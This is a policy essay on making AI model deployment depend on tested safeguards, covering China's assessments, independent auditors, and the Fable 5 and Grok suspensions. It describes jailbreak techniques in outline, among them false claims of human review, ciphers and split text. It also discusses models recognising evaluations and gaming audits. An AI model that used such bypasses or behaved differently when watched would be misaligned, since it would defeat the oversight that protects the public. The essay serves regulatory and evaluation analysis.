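A company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people has to complete a filing through its local internet regulator, a procedure that works much like prior approval. Most generative AI models need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before public release, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

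The company submits the test results in an assessment report with its filing. Under the 2024 document, it can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. It marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and must supply evidence for each "conforms". If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal part must sign the report, though one person may sign in two capacities.

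A company that misses a mark can still submit a report, but it must explain the failure and describe how it will meet the requirement later, or show that a different measure achieves the same effect. The report then concludes that the company partially meets the requirements. The document doesn't specify whether the regulator will accept this, so the marks may serve as a basis for negotiation as well as strict limits.

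Officials have asked for more than the written minimum. The article quoted by Language Log reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reported that the CAC also sent auditors to companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to examine training data and how models answered questions about politics and President Xi Jinping. These reports date from 2024, and the demands may have changed since.

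By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps that call a filed model directly had completed a simpler local registration. The announcement gives no figures for refusals or test scores, so outsiders can't tell from it how often a model fails.

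### What enforcement has covered

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI abuses, whose stated targets included unfiled models. By July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total includes action over other problems, such as missing labels on AI-generated content. Huawei's app store added a check on whether generative AI apps had filed, which helps enforce the rule to some extent even where officials don't check.

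The CAC described two relevant cases in September. In one, it ordered a company in Sichuan to take down a chatbot and image generator that lacked the required labels and safety assessment. In the other, a company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other companies' models without a safety assessment. The company received a warning and an order to correct the problem. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) interprets the Jiangsu case as a warning that companies cannot leave all compliance to the model's original developer.

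Authorities acted against both companies for skipping the assessment. Neither case shows what happens when a company completes the assessment and scores 88%, or when a filed model later falls below the pass mark. The campaign's next stage concentrated on content such as false information, impersonation and material harmful to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The public record is therefore good evidence that China enforces the duty to file, but it reveals little about how strictly China applies the percentages.

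### Children do not study the test

One advantage of the packaging test is that the children on the panel have no stake in the result and have usually never seen the package before. A manufacturer can study the published procedure, but the most direct way to pass is still to make a cap that children can't open, which is what the regulator wants.

A chatbot developer can train its model on the test questions. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but if the same questions appear in the official assessment, the score will partly measure memorization. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

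TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes an industry of agencies that already coach developers on getting their chatbots through the test. Some of this coaching may make a model comply more reliably in ordinary use, but a regulator can't distinguish that from training that only raises its test score without a separate set of secret questions.

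Attackers also study the safeguard and can share what they learn. A universal jailbreak posted online helps everyone who reads it, whereas a four-year-old who opens a bottle does not make it easier for children elsewhere to open theirs. The Chinese pass marks do not require the test questions to include jailbreaks, so a model could refuse 95% of plainly worded requests and still fail against the first competent attacker. The packaging test makes some allowance for learning, since it shows children how to open the package and then applies a lower pass mark. An AI test could have red teamers attack a model first without help and then with details of a jailbreak that worked on an earlier version, with a pass mark for each stage.

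### Borrowing from a system of content control

The first eight of China's 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism and violence. The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services. Under the 2024 document, providers should also pay attention to malware and biological and chemical weapons, but the list of 31 has no separate entry for them. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model would refuse to help with a weapon.

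The political purpose also affects what counts as overblocking. In a PNAS Nexus study that used more than 100 questions about state politics, Chinese chatbots were more likely than foreign ones to refuse or to answer inaccurately (Euronews, 2026). Such refusals are compatible with the standard's 5% limit, because it applies only to questions that the developer has classed as legitimate. Under a safety rule elsewhere, developers could likewise leave out difficult requests from chemists and security researchers if they chose the harmless requests on which a regulator measures false positives.

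A democratic government could adopt the paired pass marks without the list. It would need a narrow set of prohibited capabilities, a separate pass mark for each, and harmless questions written by the professionals most likely to run into the safeguards. Someone other than the developer would have to keep the test questions secret and replace them often.

These percentages are a poor guide to setting pass marks for dangerous capabilities. The CPSC can accept a cap that 15% of children open in five minutes because parents can also lock the medicine away, and because each failure endangers only the children in one home. A model that gave usable weapons advice in 5% of conversations could contribute to thousands of deaths. For that kind of harm, the regulator would have to base the pass mark on the damage one successful attacker could do.

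## Who checks that the safeguards work

China lets a company assess its own chatbot and sign the report. The bills in Congress would mostly use outside assessors. A rule that makes permission depend on test results probably needs them, because the developer loses money if its model fails. But an outside auditor may see only part of the system, or may depend on the developer for its next contract.

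California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, but somebody still has to check what companies disclose. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on implementing the law, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims about the risks and about whether their practices work. The report concludes that California needs a stronger pool of evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. Conditional permission makes both needs greater, because wrongly judging safeguards to be effective would put a dangerous model on the market.

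### From the claim to the report

An audit starts with a claim by the developer. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Apollo was writing about models that covertly subvert their developers, but the method also suits safeguards against misuse. An auditor can test the claim that a novice with $30,000 and three months has less than a 1% chance of getting usable weapons instructions, whereas "our safeguards are robust" is too vague to be of much use. The claim should also name the model version, the classifiers and every channel customers use to reach the model, since settings may differ between a company's own app and a cloud partner's service.

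The auditor then needs access. Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute unprotected models, so the testers could first develop an attack without safeguards and then adapt it as they faced more of them. The testers could also see what a fully successful attack would produce, which let them score partial successes precisely. Anthropic's list of known weaknesses and its exact rules on prohibited content narrowed their search.

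With this access, the testers found that a request could get past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed it. They also hid requests in ciphers and split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces within a longer passage. Anthropic patched the false-review trick and used the other findings to improve detection. Testing continued after release, and the testers and Anthropic were in contact every day during critical phases.

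Attacking the model reveals little about how the company runs it. Apollo points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. A classifier could correctly flag an attacker, but the alert could sit unread for a week. A red team would miss this, but it would appear in the logs, and an employee might mention it unprompted.

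In the last stage, assessors write a report, and the developer usually sees a draft before the public does. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a working jailbreak, as long as it has a limit.

Redaction is more difficult. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended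 on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies. The subjects differed, but deeper access may also turn up more that would harm a company if published. This is easier to solve for a conditional permission, because a regulator doesn't compete with the company. The July FRONTIER text would already require verifiers to report to the government and developers to publish a redacted copy. A law could also guarantee that the regulator gets the full report and that the public gets a note on what is missing.

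### Government testers and private verifiers

Governments, private verifiers and evaluators placed inside the company can all do this work, but they have different paymasters and powers.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the checkers can see | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to share, or what a law requires | Either side, if testing is voluntary |
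| Licensed private verifiers | The developer | What the law and the contract require | The developer, by changing verifier, unless the law forbids it; the government, by revoking the licence |
| Evaluators inside the company | Sometimes the evaluators' own donors | Internal models, records and some staff | The developer, if access is voluntary |

Government testers know about real attackers, and Anthropic credits them with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. They also have no commercial reason to please the developer. In the United States, however, they need the developer's consent for early access, because President Trump's June order made such access voluntary.

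Government testers may also face political pressure to pass a favoured company or fail an unpopular one. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, officials at a Commerce Department centre, which the story calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A statute could reduce the danger by requiring written findings and protecting the testing body's director from dismissal.

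Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the idea of private verifiers, argues for them in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Hadfield distinguishes an audit of whether a company kept its word from "an independent crash test of the products themselves". A conditional permission needs the crash test, because a company can follow its own safety framework perfectly and still have weak safeguards. Hadfield wants the government to decide how much risk is acceptable and licensed verifiers to do the testing.

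Hadfield replies to those who would simply fund CAISI that adequate tests don't exist yet, and that a market would draw investment and talent into inventing them. This is a good argument for spending more on testing, but a weaker one for letting the developer choose and pay the tester, since a government could also pay private groups to invent tests.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have this access, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings and that the evaluators work in its offices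 on its equipment. For METR's study of research speed, its staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They were not paid but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November the company announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

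| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; can publish only on released models |
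| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, though the full findings go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which at least lets readers judge how much it could see.

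Conversations with staff are more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

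Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. The OpenAI pilots mostly examine whether models misbehave during training and internal use, and METR's Anthropic study measured the speed of research. Neither tests whether a customer can jailbreak a public model. For a conditional permission, they are useful evidence about how to arrange access, but they don't yet show how well outsiders working inside a company can check safeguards against misuse.

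In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and adds that it is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's openness about Anthropic's redactions suggests it is willing to embarrass the company. But Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, a protection that an AI evaluator could get only from a law.

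Pressure from the White House has not changed this. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor, form internal monitoring teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then.

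The dates add detail to a September accord. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* called its commitments "morally binding", but Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord nonbinding. There is no date by which auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

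### How Volkswagen passed

Carmakers in the United States must have each model certified as meeting emissions limits before they can sell it, so permission depends on a measured safeguard. The official test ran the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds, with nobody steering. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that monitored steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

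In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable instruments while driving diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a supposed fix. California's regulator tested repaired cars in 2015 and still found excess emissions. That September, Volkswagen admitted that it had deceived regulators, after they made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation.

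A Volkswagen employee helped expose the company's emissions cheating. In August 2015, the employee told California's regulator, against supervisors' instructions, that the cars treated emissions differently in tests on rollers than on the road, according to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 guilty plea.

The regulators' power to refuse permission worked well once they had the evidence. But their standard test was predictable, and for about six years it measured an operating mode that drivers rarely used.

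### How a weak AI safeguard could pass

An AI developer could deceive auditors with a simpler method than Volkswagen's software. It could run strict classifiers during the audit and loosen them later, when customers complained about blocked requests or computing costs rose. The tested version can also differ from the deployed one without any intent to deceive. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. Testing the launch candidate helps, but the company can still change a classifier's threshold afterward.

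The best remedy is to sample the live service, much as the West Virginia researchers tested cars on the road. Suppose a configuration error leaves the classifier off for 2% of traffic. An auditor sends requests that a working classifier would always block, at random times and from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts. With 150 such requests, the chance of missing the gap is 0.98^150, or about 5%. If the error affects only a cloud partner's version, the auditor has to sample that version separately.

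These tests should be unannounced, and the developer must not be able to recognise the accounts used. It could easily spot an account registered to a known testing company. Some models are available only to vetted customers, so the regulator may need legal authority to use cover identities. The regulator would also have to protect testers from the consequences of breaching the developer's terms of use, since the tests would require them to do so.

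Unless the test questions stay secret, a developer could also train its safeguards on them, as it could with China's question banks. But outsiders can't repeat a secret test, and Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, argues that both access and repeatable tests matter, EconoTimes reported. A regulator could publish the method and scores, and let a second auditor rerun the secret questions.

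A model might also recognise a test even if nobody intended it to. Apollo gives this as one reason why testing a finished model is insufficient, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. A model that refuses a weapons question because it resembles a safety test may be less likely to refuse the same question inside a long, ordinary-looking project. Separate classifiers are probably less prone to this, though one trained mostly on red teamers' prompts could still work best against that style of attack. Auditors can make their requests more realistic, for example by basing them on anonymised real conversations. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the request as a possible test, and Transluce has negotiated access to the unedited reasoning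 of OpenAI's models.

Auditors may themselves have reasons to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor that hopes to keep its access, or whose staff hope to work at the company, still has a reason to be lenient even if it refuses payment.

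Assigning auditors at random might make their reports more truthful. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on factories in Gujarat, India. Factories ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made several changes at once, the results can't be attributed to random assignment alone, but a regulator could adopt all of the changes together.

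Employees are often the first to know that a test was unrepresentative. State AI laws already include whistleblower protection, and a conditional permission should extend it to contractors and auditors' staff. Employees also need a separate channel to the regulator. Under OpenAI's current terms, an assessor must involve the company before discussing a complaint about it, so people are unlikely to take complaints to the assessor.

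### Whether there are enough testers

Hadfield, who supports mandatory verification, concedes that the strongest independent work comes from "a few small outfits" such as METR, Apollo and Transluce. These three are also the main organisations in OpenAI's programme, and METR works at Anthropic too. The government is also short of people. The US Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, had hired only 10 by late May, according to Defense One (2026). The Carnegie report's contributors also show how small the field is. One works at Transluce, and others have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California government.

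A regulator that required audits nobody could perform would either stop every release or accept superficial work. Accepting superficial work seems more likely, because companies would press for approval and new firms would appear to supply the audits. Anthropic is already using Accenture, a large consultancy, as well as the biosecurity group SecureBio. A consultancy has far more staff than a nonprofit, but general auditing experience is little help in finding a universal jailbreak.

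The number of people required may be manageable, though. METR's study of research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. If six companies each released four major models a year, a similar study of each model would occupy about 14 people full-time. A proper audit of safeguards might need ten times as much work because it would cover areas such as biology, cyberattacks and monitoring. That would still take only about 140 people, but they would need rare skills.

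Money is less of an obstacle. METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. That is 0.1% of the revenue at which the July FRONTIER text would require a company to hire a verifier. A small levy on developers could therefore support several such groups. It would also let the regulator pay auditors, so they wouldn't depend on the developers they audit for income.

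Some of the remedies will not work until there are more testers. Random assignment achieves little with only three qualified groups, particularly if each already works for several of the companies. Until then, a regulator could reserve full audits for the models with the most dangerous capabilities, combine government and private testers in one team, and use automated attacks for routine checks of the live service. It would also need enough skilled staff to repeat part of each audit, because otherwise it could not tell which auditors to trust.

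## How permission is lost and regained: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

When a safeguard fails after release, a regulator has to decide whether the developer may keep offering the model while it fixes the safeguard. The US government faced this decision in June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The government had no published standard for safeguards and no established procedure for suspending a model, so it used export controls. Indonesia and Malaysia had made a similar decision about the chatbot Grok in January.

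### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. CEPA, a policy research group, notes that the US and the UK had reviewed the model before launch.

By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the report reached the government almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and stressed that other companies' frontier models were a worry too. Axios reported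 that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

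Lutnick's order barred access only for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### An export rule used as a safety rule

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

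Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence to be required when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order nevertheless covered foreigners from every country. It applied inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country.

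It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The deemed-export rule also leaves out compiled software, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

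The department could have replied that access might transfer some of the technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on the answers of a better one (distillation). It could also have argued, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggested in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that some answers might themselves be controlled information, for instance if they helped someone build software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later.

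Neither provision sets a standard for AI safeguards. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had given agencies until August to develop a process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and imposed them "until further notice". Anthropic therefore lost permission for failing to meet an unwritten standard, and the letter included no instructions for meeting it.

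### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* cautions that much of the public record is secondhand and comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Still, the main arguments on each side are fairly clear.

The government was worried about the capabilities that the safeguards were holding back. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and Anthropic had warned that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

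Officials also thought Anthropic was too relaxed about the problem. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

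Trust between Anthropic and the administration was already low. The administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation which the White House said had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's side said the company had cut off access without needing a threat. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. Some observers suspected retaliation, but Sacks denied any connection.

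Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

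This is strong evidence that the reported output provided little or no uplift. Anthropic made the comparison in its own defence, but anyone with the report could repeat it. At least one outsider who read the report, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, agreed with the company, telling Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. The ban also left foreign attackers able to get the same help from Kimi.

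However, the comparison doesn't establish whether the safeguards were sound. Anthropic's classifiers should have blocked the behaviour, if only as part of their safety margin, but didn't. On 12 June officials had little basis for judging whether a variation of the method would reach the more dangerous capabilities. That uncertainty could justify a short restriction while someone checked, but it is a weaker justification for 18 days of controls, since testers could have quickly run the comparison with other models.

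### Why nobody can promise a jailbreak-proof model

During the suspension, a report of unclear origin circulated that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. In Fortune on 18 June, Herrera and Nolan attributed it only to "press accounts". Axios had mentioned the idea three days earlier as "one option" for ending the dispute, without attributing a demand to any official. Sacks described a narrower demand, that Anthropic fix the particular bypass or withdraw the model.

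If officials did want a guarantee, no developer could have given one. According to Herrera and Nolan, many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical fix.

One reason is that people can phrase a request in endless ways, so testers can try only a tiny share of them. The other is that legitimate and malicious users often need the same help, and their requests may look identical. To avoid all such mistakes, a developer would have to refuse the whole subject and recognise every disguised request about it.

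A rule that withdrew permission after any successful bypass would therefore eventually bar every capable model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, warned that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the UK institute's record of finding universal jailbreaks supports it.

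### How the models came back

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, two weeks after the order. Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

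Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards. It relies mainly on access checks, so the government could limit the risk by choosing who used it. Fable 5 was for the general public and depended much more on its classifiers.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had added the classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model might still provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days that coding was more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions.

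CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no scores. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards as well, its judgement can't explain why the department suspended the model. The judgement also doesn't show how much the new classifier contributed to the decision to restore access.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick gave other reasons for lifting the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

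Anthropic also made more detailed promises of its own. It would give government testers early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It would tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also planned round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

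These commitments could make future failures easier to catch, but none of those reported requires Anthropic to maintain a set level of performance, such as a 99% block rate. Anthropic also can't tell in advance which change of circumstances would bring the controls back. When Mythos 5 returned, Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. They also reported that Amodei's hands-off role in the talks had reduced friction, but under a standing rule it shouldn't matter who negotiates.

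### Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to create sexualised images of real people without their consent, including images of children. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to xAI and to Musk's social media company, X Corp, on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the regulator considered the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users reporting abuse. The MCMC blocked Grok on 11 January and said the block would last until X had effective safeguards.

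Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier. Its officials said initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornographic content from real photos of Indonesian residents (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*).

Malaysia's procedure was better than the American one in some respects. The regulator publicly identified the harm and a law that the content might break, and the company had two chances to respond before losing access. The evidence was also easier to judge, because anyone could see the images. Officials deciding about Fable 5 had to assess a technical report on a possible cyber threat, and delay might have been more dangerous in that case.

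Restoring access required much weaker proof. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), Malaysia relied on the company's explanations and "initial confirmation" that the safeguards were in place, and said monitoring would continue. Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February after X sent a written commitment. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* describes the commitment as a set of plans, but VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that X said it had already taken the steps. Indonesian officials promised to verify and keep testing the measures, and to block Grok again if they found violations.

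A test gave reason to doubt such assurances. After X announced new restrictions, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and asked for sexualised versions. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Musk's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. In 17 cases it did so even after the reporters had said the images would be used to humiliate the person. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that the problem continued.

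X may have used different settings in Malaysia and Indonesia, so these results don't prove that Grok's safeguards were failing there when access returned. But either regulator could have run a similar test locally in a few days, and a small sample would have been enough to detect a failure rate that high.

### Which failures should count

A standing rule needs to distinguish minor failures from dangerous ones. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a new US agency that would match its response to the problem:

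| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate uplift for misuse | Narrower access, conditions on deployment and more logging |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order and a classified review |

This would probably have put the Fable 5 bypass in the first row, based on Anthropic's evidence, though officials might have argued for the third. Read literally, the third row would cover every model with a high-risk capability, because people can bypass every known safeguard with enough effort. The rule would need to set a threshold, such as a universal jailbreak that an expert can find in less than a certain number of hours, or one that a novice can use.

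The severity scale that Anthropic is developing with other companies could help sort safeguard failures, but a low score should be provisional until testers have tried to extend the bypass technique. Testing this way would address the government's most reasonable worry about Fable 5 without treating every small bypass as an emergency.

### How long a repair may take

Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to take down the models and no clear description of the threat. In Malaysia, eight days passed between the first notice and the block. Either period could be right for some failures, so a single deadline would make little sense. Even an hour matters if criminals are already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, but there is time for a careful repair if a narrow bypass only reproduces what other models offer.

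Rasser suggests an emergency review within 72 hours, after which the agency could impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency produced a written finding within the next 30 days. Seventy-two hours is short, but the agency would only have to check one reported bypass against tests it had already run before release.

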